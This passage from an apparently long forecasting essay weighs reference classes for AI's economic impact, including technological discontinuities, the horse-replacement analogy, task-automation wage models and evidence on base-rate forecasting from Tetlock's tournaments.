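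An insurer with a million customers can try several ways of grouping people and keep the ones that predict deaths best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* defends this method for large numbers of predictions but accepts that it can't settle a single case. The arrival of advanced AI is a single case, so nobody can test the groupings in advance. A forecaster can only work out what each candidate grouping implies.

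### The classes people propose for AI

People who expect little disruption usually compare AI with earlier machines that people feared. That history suggests AI will wipe out some occupations but won't cause lasting mass unemployment.

Economists often prefer to compare AI with *general-purpose technologies*, meaning technologies like electricity that spread through most of the economy and make other inventions possible. Electricity had large effects, but they came slowly. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took about two more decades to reach half, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to get much benefit from the motors. If AI follows the same pattern, it will have large effects, but over decades.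 It may spread faster because firms can access it through computers they already own, although they still have to reorganize work around it.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests comparing AI with a much rarer class of events, changes in the growth rate of the whole economy. He estimated that human output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years after people took up farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up by a factor of more than 200 the first time and about 60 the second. Hanson calculated that a third change of similar size would make the world economy double in a week to a month.

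Two cases are weak evidence for that forecast, and they may not be separate events. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes world output over the last 10,000 years as fitting a hyperbolic curve, on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date, so output must stop following it at some point. The size of British warships also followed a hyperbola for two centuries, one that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, but the trend ended. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that about 40 years passed before anyone built a ship that was larger, on many measures, than the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s.

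The AI researcher Paul Christiano draws a milder forecast from the same history. According to the French AI safety center CeSIA, he compares even a gradual arrival of powerful AI to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a transformation that took a century would take one to ten years.

The most alarming comparison is with the horse. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people might lose their place in production as horses had. Railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from stations, and the number of American horses and mules rose through the nineteenth century to about 26 million around 1915. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over the work horses still did, and by 1960 about 3 million remained. A forecaster in 1900 who relied on the record of steam power would have expected horses to keep thriving.

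Unlike horses, people can own shares, vote and buy things from each other, which gives them ways to share in the gains from machines and reasons to go on paying each other. The comparison with horses also rests on a single case, so it shows that a long rise in demand for some kind of labor can end quickly, but not how often that happens.

### How often technology jumps

Another approach is to treat AI as one technology among many and ask how often progress in a technology has been discontinuous. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to measure this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. The group chose measures such as the longest bridge span or the fastest Atlantic crossing, estimated the past rate of progress on each, and expressed every jump as the number of years it would have taken at that rate.

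Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, it has gained 200, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so it has jumped 95 years ahead of the trend. For measures that had been growing exponentially, AI Impacts made the same comparison with an exponential trend. It called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and *robust* if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

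The group examined 38 trends. It found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them, and at least one large and robust jump in 12, or 32%. Ten events produced all the large and robust jumps, including these:

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
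| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 |

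The trends studied by AI Impacts (2019) had an average of 0.001 large and robust jumps a year each, or about a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound because it searched for jumps. It started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from people who answered its questions on social media, and a random sample of trends would probably contain fewer jumps. Other errors lower the estimate, because the group studied certain trends for only part of their history and set aside jumps where the earlier data were poor. For example, it did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press as robust.

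Some of the jumps came from steady underlying progress. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner of the time, but it couldn't fly far. Planes improved steadily in both speed and range. When they could cross the Atlantic in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped. A forecaster could have anticipated this by following airplanes instead of only the ocean record. Grace points out that anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump too. AI could produce a sudden change in the same way, if steady improvement took it past the level at which firms can trust it to work without supervision.

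A jump on one measure may also have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Conversely, penicillin transformed medicine, but American syphilis deaths were already falling quickly, and it did not put them ten or more years ahead of that trend. The AI Impacts figures are therefore base rates for capability forecasts, but poor evidence about effects.

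AI Impacts' historical cases are an awkward guide to AI, even for capabilities. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of past progress, so a field that is already improving quickly needs an enormous jump to qualify. If some measure of AI performance doubled every year, a large jump, equal to 100 years of progress, would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Even a ten-year jump would multiply it about a thousandfold. AI could overturn an industry within a few years without leaving its trend, and AI Impacts would correctly record no discontinuity. AI Impacts did study two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years or more in either. But the image data covered only two years of earlier progress, and the chess data ended in 2018.

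Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramics and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. If this pattern holds, someone who sees a jump should expect faster progress to follow instead of a return to the old trend. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking.

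The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove the bias toward suspected jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*). He judged that 19 of them had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the technologies. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. Eight technologies were on both lists, and AI Impacts had found large and robust jumps in three of them, which fits his guess.

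Sempere relied on his own judgment after reading mostly encyclopedia entries, and he admitted that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. His annual rate also depends on the starting date. The wait for a big discontinuity averaged 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, when he counted from the first mention of each technology. It averaged 88 years, or about 1% a year, when he counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. Those averages cover only technologies that had a discontinuity, so the chance is lower for a technology that may never have one. For AI, he raised the figures by intuition to a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity at some point.

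Some critics think the whole exercise is misguided because, with enough archives and hindsight, a researcher can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. They would ask instead whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. European ships, for example, improved gradually, but the Aztecs had never seen the earlier ones. This is a fair objection to using the AI Impacts figures to reassure workers or governments, because a change can follow a smooth trend and still leave them no time to react.

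### The dispute over the "outside view"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had worked on the AI Impacts study, proposed that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". "Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, but he complained that people had also come to use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction, and adjusting a guess to correct for a suspected bias. He thought only about a fifth of the uses he heard involved a reference class. The other practices gained credibility from experiments that supported comparison with similar past cases but had never tested those practices. Kokotajlo didn't object to reference classes, but he wanted people to say which method they were using, even when it was a wild guess.

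The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that new terms would help, since people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". His test is whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. In the experiments that made the method famous, people predicted, for example, how late they would finish their Christmas shopping from how late they had finished in earlier years. A new railway passes Yudkowsky's test. AI may pass if the class is general-purpose technologies, because steam engines and computers differ so much from each other. The comparison with horses fails because horses are only one case, and a class needs more than one.

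Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, defended the old term. In his experience people usually made clear what they meant by it, and he thought it better to argue directly with those who relied too much on base rates. He also answered the worry that anyone can pick a class to suit a conclusion by pointing to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which people predict political events. A coup in a given country belongs to many classes, and forecasters have to choose among them by intuition, yet base rates still seemed to help. Garfinkel took this as at least a little evidence that the problem is manageable. Most people also reason badly about complicated events from their own theories, so even a rough base rate may improve on their own judgment.

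One of Garfinkel's examples is less convincing now than when he gave it. Some people had argued that AI matched insects just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should follow soon after computers matched the human brain. Garfinkel replied that experts had formed the same impression decades earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec thought around 1990 that it had only recently done so. Garfinkel thought people should have given these earlier impressions more weight. But AI has since advanced much faster than a forecaster who relied on them would have expected. The impressions showed that experts are poor at comparing AI with insects. That is a reason to discount the argument, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI will improve.

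Garfinkel's case for base rates is persuasive for questions like those in the tournaments, where there are many past elections or coups to draw on and the outcome is known within a few years. It is weaker for AI, where Kokotajlo's advice is useful because it makes the choice of reference class explicit, so critics can dispute it.

### Weighing several classes openly

Forecasters who can't tell which class is right can use several. They name each class, state its frequency, give it a weight and change the weights to see how far the answer moves. One example is the question of whether the world economy will be growing several times faster than its present 3% or so a year by 2036. The AI Impacts figures concern capabilities, so they don't apply. Hanson's changes in growth do apply, but their frequency depends on whether it is measured per decade or per doubling of world output. There has been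 one such change, the Industrial Revolution, in the 12,000 years or so since farming began, which gives about 0.1% per decade. But world output has doubled only about 14 times since farming began, with about seven of those doublings coming since the Industrial Revolution. One change in 14 doublings is 7% per doubling, or about 3% per decade at present growth.

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Two of them, the domestication of plants and the steam engine, plausibly contributed to a change in the growth rate. If AI has the same 2-in-24 chance, spread over its first 50 years, its chance is about 2% per decade. The comparison with horses provides no frequency, so the 30% below is an invented figure for the chance that AI would replace most human labor within the decade and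 speed up growth that much. The weights are also only illustrative.

| Comparison | Basis of the figure | Chance by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in growth, counted by year | 1 in 12,000 years | 0.1% | 20% |
| Changes in growth, counted by doubling | 1 in 14 doublings | 3% | 30% |
| General-purpose technologies | 2 in 24, over 50 years | 2% | 40% |
| Horses | A guess from one case | 30% | 10% |

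The weighted average is about 5%. Shifting weight among the first three rows keeps it between 3% and 6%. Dropping the horses lowers it to 2%, and giving them a weight of 30% raises it to 10%. Almost two-thirds of the 5% comes from the horses, the only row not based on a frequency, so a skeptic and a believer who compared their tables would agree about most of the history and disagree about whether AI will replace people as engines replaced horses.

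## When does an argument that conditions have changed deserve weight?

Anyone who thinks AI will replace workers as engines replaced horses is making a structural argument. Some arguments of this kind have been right, but clever people can produce one in any generation. Five questions help a forecaster sort them:

1. Why did the earlier predictions fail?
2. Did that reason depend on a condition that could change?
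3. Has the condition changed, by a measure that anyone can check?
4. Could someone have made the same argument, with equal force, before one of the earlier failures?
5. If the argument is right, what should people see soon?

A forecaster who can't explain why earlier predictions failed has no grounds for thinking that the reason no longer applies. An argument that would have been just as convincing before an earlier failure has in effect already been tested. A forecaster who names an early sign of the change can't keep postponing the predicted date, as someone who expects the risk to rise over time can.

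### Malthus

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that unchecked population grows faster than the food supply. He reasoned that when wages rose, more children survived, more workers competed for the same land, and wages fell again. His account fit the past well. The Black Death killed a third to a half of the English in the 1340s, and real wages roughly doubled over the next century. When the population recovered, workers lost most of that gain.

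Malthus was replying to writers who thought the future would be better, including the French philosopher Condorcet, who expected farmers to get more food from the same land and couples to choose smaller families. Condorcet was right on both points. England had about 8.7 million people in 1801 and more than 30 million in 1901, and the later population ate better. From the 1870s, couples had fewer children.

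Condorcet could have explained that earlier hopes had failed because farming methods improved too slowly to keep ahead of births, and that this could change. But in 1798 nobody could check whether it had. England's population had twice reached roughly five million, around 1300 and around 1650, and stopped growing both times. By the 1790s it was far past that level and wages had not collapsed, which was a sign that the old pattern was breaking. However, Britain held no census until 1801, and the prominent writer Richard Price thought the population was shrinking. Forecasters had good reason to side with Malthus in 1798, but much less once the censuses began.

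### American house prices

In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, chief economic adviser to President George W. Bush, told CNBC that the United States had never had a nationwide fall in house prices. Prices had fallen in the Depression, but an official index that begins in 1975 had risen every year.

House prices had slumped in some places, such as Texas after oil prices fell in the 1980s, but kept rising elsewhere. Lenders usually wanted a down payment and proof of income, so most owners could keep paying through a bad year and few had to sell at once. The record therefore depended on how lenders behaved, which had changed. Subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit histories, made up less than a tenth of new mortgages in 2001 and about a fifth in 2005. Many of these borrowers could repay only by refinancing or selling at a higher price, so even a pause in price growth would push a lot of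 them into default at the same time.

Trade publications printed the lending figures, so anyone could check them. The same warning would have been weaker in the slump of the early 1990s, when such loans were rare. There was also an early sign, because unusually many people who borrowed in 2006 missed their first few payments. National house prices fell by about 27% between 2006 and 2012.

The optimists of the 2000s also had a structural argument, that modern finance and skilled central bankers had made the economy stable. It deserved less weight because Americans had said much the same about their new central bank in the 1920s and been wrong.

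### Earlier claims that machines could think

Someone who says today only that machines now replace brains as well as muscles is repeating an argument that has failed several times. *The Triple Revolution* said in 1964 that computers were taking over from people. A year later, according to Chicago Booth Review, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In a 1983 chapter (reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus in 2015), Wassily Leontief wrote that computers were replacing people's mental functions just as mechanical power had replaced their muscles. He thought any worker who followed specific instructions could in principle be replaced by a machine.

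Leontief (1979) had also made a more careful argument in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, which held that earlier predictions had failed because the working week was shrinking. Machines had reduced the need for labor, but workers had taken the reduction as leisure, and the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. The decline then stopped, and the normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977, so Leontief expected technological unemployment to become involuntary.

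He attributed the earlier failures to a condition that could change, and he had a figure to show that it had. He was still wrong, because he had picked the wrong condition. The working week had stopped shrinking more than 20 years before American unemployment fell to 3.5% in 1969, so shorter hours can't have kept people in work. Anyone could have made his argument in 1964, just before that fall. Unemployment passed 10% in 1982, which seemed to prove him right, but it has generally stayed far below that level since.

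### Why horses kept their jobs for so long

Leontief's comparison with horses is more useful than his argument about hours, because people also predicted the end of the horse several times before it came. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, some observers of England's canal boom, which began around 1750, expected much less work for horses, since a horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways did destroy some horse-drawn trades, reducing the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But new work around the stations more than made up for this, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

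The predictions failed because each new machine did only part of a horse's work. This was true only while there were places, such as fields and city streets, where no machine could go, and cars, trucks and tractors could go there. Even so, the change was slow enough for people to miss it. In 1915 a tractor seller assured farmers in a booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses, although the number of horses had been falling for 25 years.

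The economist Brad DeLong applies the same reasoning to people in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*. He argues that every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine needed something to control it, and human brains did this best, so more machines meant more work for brains. This explains the earlier failures better than Leontief's account does, because it also covers the decades after 1945, when hours stopped falling and employment kept growing. DeLong's explanation depends on machines needing people to guide them.

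For some work that condition has changed since 1983. Computers then carried out steps that a programmer had written in advance. Chatbots now attempt tasks for which nobody wrote a program, and AI agents can write, run and correct software for hours without help. Leontief named creative imagination as the one faculty machines seemed unable to replace, but software now writes fiction and draws pictures that many people can't tell from human work. So DeLong's argument is worded like the older ones but has evidence they lacked.

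### If machines can do the new tasks too

New tasks have kept replacing the ones that machines took over, and many economists expect this to continue. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) question whether new tasks are really new. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. They therefore divide work into basic steps that never change and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines can do harder steps, so a new job protects people only if it includes a step that machines still can't do.

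A small version of their model shows what this does to wages. Suppose an economy has L workers and enough machines to do the work of K workers, and that it needs some of every task. Workers are scarce, and earn more than a machine that does the same amount of work, as long as the share of tasks that machines can do stays below K/(K + L). With 100 workers and machines equal to 300, that share is 75%. Above it, there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some have to compete with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. The table gives the wage as a multiple of what a worker would earn with no machines at all. (The numbers are invented, and they assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that more of one task only poorly makes up for less of another.)

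| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if machines equal 300 workers | Wage if machines equal 900 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages first rise with automation and then fall. Building more machines delays the fall, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. At 75% automation, tripling the number of machines raises the wage from 1 to 4. Once machines can do everything, investment can no longer delay the fall.

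The table also shows why two centuries of rising wages can't settle the dispute. Until automation is far advanced, an economy where wages will eventually collapse looks the same as one where they will rise forever. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise forever only if enough harder tasks always remain as machines improve, and otherwise they eventually collapse. Even with many hard tasks left, a sudden burst of automation can make wages collapse until investment catches up. If machines can do everything within five or twenty years, wages collapse while output grows about ten times faster than usual.

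Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages, although he assumes computers will be able to do all work. He argues that workers would earn the value of the computing power their work saves. He expects average wages to end up higher than before such AI arrives, even though workers' share of total income falls toward zero. Full automation may therefore not bring mass unemployment, so forecasters should treat the two as separate predictions.

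Restrepo also assumes that computing power will grow without limit. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that it will. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain on the way to full automation, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most skilled part of a job.

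### Comparative advantage

The best-known reply to the horse comparison is Ricardo's theory of trade. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing would take time from her legal work. Mokyr and colleagues argue that most people will likewise have something useful to do even if machines become better at nearly everything.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives a counterexample. Suppose a horse can plow one acre a day or haul a ton 5 miles, while a tractor can plow five acres or haul a ton 50 miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up 5 miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10. The horse has the comparative advantage in plowing, so a farmer who owns both should let the horse plow an acre and use the tractor's spare time to haul a ton another 10 miles. But if that extra hauling earns less than it costs to feed and look after the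 horse, the farmer does better to get rid of it. Horses lost their work even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

The reply from comparative advantage is therefore true but incomplete. A person will always be relatively best at some task, but that task may not pay enough to live on. Whether it does depends on how scarce machines are. In the example, the horse is worth keeping if the tractor is so busy that an hour of its time is valuable.

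Restrepo's figures suggest that computers are still scarce in this sense. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, or as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching the brains of some 160 million American workers would take 1,600 to 160,000 times as much computing power, or about 11 to 17 doublings. The figure for the world's computers dates from 2023 and is already too low, and a machine may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job. Still, comparative advantage should protect many workers for some years after AI can do their jobs, though the protection should be shorter if companies build data centers faster.

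### Tasks that are hard to separate

Garicano, Li and Wu (*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, 2026) point out that employers pay for jobs, which combine several tasks, and that the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate those tasks. A clerk who answers simple questions and also handles complaints has what they call a weak bundle, because a chatbot can take the simple questions and leave the rest. The job becomes narrower, and if customers don't buy much more when the service gets cheaper, the firm needs fewer clerks. In a strong bundle, the person who does one task has to do the others as well, so AI makes workers better at the job without replacing them, as it has for radiologists.

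This argument assumes that the cost of separating tasks will stay high, but AI can lower it. Much of that cost comes from the information people lose when they hand work to each other. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can change which tasks make up a job by reducing this loss, without automating anything. He adds that keeping tasks bundled can save the senior worker's job while eliminating that of the junior worker who used to do the automated task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which a worker who hands a whole sequence of steps to AI needs only enough skill to check the final result.

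Bundling also protects people only from machines that can do part of a job. An employer with a system that could do every task in the bundle would have no reason to separate the tasks. Strong bundles therefore explain why AI has eliminated few occupations so far, but they are much weaker evidence about what will happen if AI keeps improving.

### The speed of adoption

People have taken up generative AI unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that by August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. By the tracker's calculation, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

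The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom oliviahelens quotes at length in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, object that this comparison ignores hours of use and cost. A personal computer was an expensive purchase, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. Measured by hours, adoption is much less impressive. In August 2026 American workers used generative AI for 5.3% of their working time, which saved them 2.1% of their total working time. If employers had used all the saved time to cut jobs rather than to produce more, about one job in 50 would have gone.

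Use at work may also have stopped growing. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers who used generative AI in their jobs rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. In August it was 40.5%. Surveys fluctuate, so the drop may mean little, but there is no sign of rapid growth over those nine months. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", since fewer than half of the workers in most tasks use AI. Clerical workers use it less than economists predicted from the nature of their work, possibly because of privacy rules.

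These surveys can miss the kind of adoption that matters most for unemployment. They record whether people with jobs use AI, so they would not count work that a firm had handed over to AI entirely. The speed of adoption is weak evidence for either side. It is evidence of coming job losses only if firms will reorganize their work as quickly as individuals sign up for a chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will take decades to adopt AI. Narayanan told a Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) audience that the automation of most cognitive labor is worth taking seriously, but that the real bottlenecks come after the technology works. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself for three hours and became better than any human. Self-driving cars could not learn that way, and developers spent about 20 years testing them on real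 roads. Firms also have to change their procedures, and governments have to change their laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view assumes that people will go on setting the pace of change. That could change if AI systems do much of the reorganizing themselves, or if new firms that rely on AI from the start take customers from slower ones. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a slow change can still be complete, as the replacement of horses was. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is better evidence against mass layoffs by a near date than against eventual replacement, because occupations that shrink over several decades can do so mostly through retirement.

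### Work that people want a person to do

Some buyers want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose effort is the point of the sport. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of this work can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything else.

Workers stay scarce as long as the share of tasks that only people may do is greater than L/(K + L). With 100 workers (L) and machines equal to 900 (K), that share must be above 10%. With machines equal to 9,900, it only has to be above 1%. A richer economy could therefore keep everyone employed on a small share of human-only tasks, if buyers spent freely on them.

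Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a machine that gave better diagnoses because it lacked "the human touch". Many would not, and medicine and care employ far more people than sport or religion. Horses kept a few jobs that required a horse, such as racing and pony rides, but those employed only a small part of the old horse population. The argument requires people to prefer a person even when the machine is both better and cheaper, for ordinary services as well as rare ones.

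### How much an argument can move an estimate

DeLong's claim that machines will no longer need people to guide them does well on most of the five questions. It explains why earlier warnings failed, and the condition it names has visibly changed in software and some office work, though judging by measured hours, it seems to have changed much less elsewhere. The claim does worst on the question of what people should see soon, because those who make it rarely say what should happen to jobs by what date.

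Suppose an argument did well on all five. A forecaster should still remember that people produce plausible structural arguments whether or not conditions have changed. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that the mechanism that used to keep people in work has stopped working. If it has, mass unemployment has a 30% chance of following within ten years, and if it hasn't, the chance is 2%. Without any argument, the estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

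A merely plausible argument adds almost nothing. If one is available every time conditions change, and 80% of the time when they don't, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and the estimated probability of mass unemployment rises to 5.4%. An argument that passes all five questions should be much rarer in quiet periods. If one is available before 60% of real changes and in 10% of quiet periods, the likelihood ratio is 6. The probability that conditions have changed then rises from 10% to 40%, and the estimated probability of mass unemployment to about 13%.

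Nobody has counted how often arguments that pass such a test are wrong, so the 10% is a guess. It shouldn't be much lower, because Leontief's 1979 argument passed three of the five questions and was wrong. The questions also come from cases whose outcomes are known, which makes them look more reliable than they are. But even a forecaster who trusted the test far more, and used a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise the estimate only to about 21%, because the 30% limits it. Showing that the old mechanism has stopped working is a reason to set the old record aside, but a forecaster still needs separate evidence about what will happen without that mechanism. Condorcet was right that farm output would grow faster than the population, but he could not have concluded from that alone that British wages would grow only slowly for another half-century.

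## Do forecasters who start from base rates do better?

A forecaster who starts from a base rate, and moves away from it only as far as a good argument justifies, will seldom predict a sudden change. Psychologists have tested whether this approach makes forecasts more accurate, mostly with questions about politics, and found a modest gain. They know much less about whether it helps with events that are rare or decades away.

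### Experts against simple rules

From 1987 to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts, and he analyzed them in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's summary of the book, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, a country's economy could grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more.

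Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules. One rule gave each outcome its usual frequency, and another assumed that a country's recent trend would continue. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the trend rule beat all the experts and that formal statistical models did better still. Many experts did worse than chance.

The weakest forecasters were those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who "know one big thing" and apply it confidently to everything. Foxes, who combine many small ideas and distrust grand schemes, did better. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, hedgehogs also predicted change too often. This finding should worry people who predict discontinuities, because they often reason from one big idea, such as that machines can now think.

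The trend rule won because most trends continued over the one to five years that most of the questions covered. But it can never predict a sudden change, so someone who always used it would do well in most years and miss every crash.

Tetlock thinks people exaggerate how badly his experts did. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said it was dangerous to use his book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit.

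### An hour of training

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which five university teams gave daily probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It had recruited thousands of volunteers, so it could also run experiments on them.

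*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them to look for comparison classes and base rates, to average independent estimates, and to change a forecast only as much as new evidence justified. Trained volunteers had better Brier scores than untrained ones in each of the four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%.

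A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 80% averages 0.16 on the Brier scale from 0 to 1. A 10% improvement would bring her to 0.144, about what she would average if she could always say 83% and still be calibrated. That is a small gain, but the training took only an hour. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this result a rare exception, since there is little evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

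The experiment doesn't show that base rates caused the gain. In the first year, the project trained another group to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. That group improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about base rates, so perhaps any lesson in careful thinking would have helped. Trained volunteers also revised their forecasts more often that year, which accounted for part of their advantage.

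The volunteers' written explanations provide more direct evidence. In the fourth year, trained volunteers could tick which of ten principles they had used for each forecast, and they ticked at least one for 69% of 6,714 explanations. Using comparison classes was the only principle clearly associated with better accuracy. Principles about politics, such as knowing the key players, made no clear difference. Reviewing past mistakes was associated with worse accuracy, probably because people do it after a bad forecast.

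Chang and colleagues scored each forecast relative to other forecasts on the same question, so the result can't be due to people using comparison classes on easier questions. But the better forecasters may have liked comparison classes more. To find out, researchers would have to teach each principle to a separate, randomly chosen group, which the project did not do.

Training was only one reason the project won. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues also credit teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts, and "superforecasters", the top 2% of volunteers each year, whom the project grouped into elite teams. Those teams beat prediction markets, where people bet on events, by 15% to 30%. About 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year, so most weren't just lucky.

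### Base rate first, then small steps

Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust it using the inside view. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of. (Kahneman and Tversky's procedure reaches a similar result from the other direction, by pulling an intuitive estimate toward the average of the reference class.)

Suppose a forecaster is estimating whether a coalition government will fall within twelve months. In this invented example, 10 of 40 similar governments did, so the base rate is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. One of the governing parties now threatens to leave. Such threats were twice as common in governments that fell as in those that survived, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 3, which raises the forecast to 40%.

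Forecasters should keep lowering the estimate even without news, because less time remains for the government to fall. If the hazard is constant, the chance after six quiet months is 1 − 0.6^(1/2), or about 23%, so the estimate should drop by about three points a month. IARPA scored forecasts for every day they stood, so volunteers who left an old number in place lost accuracy each day.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a 2015 paper on the tournament, lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Tetlock advises making many small changes and an occasional big one when the evidence calls for it. Frequent updating may partly reflect a forecaster's effort, but the coalition example shows why it should help on its own.

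### Pushing an average away from 50%

Averaging several forecasts cancels out some of their errors, but the average is often not extreme enough. Suppose four forecasters all start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had all four should put the odds at (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

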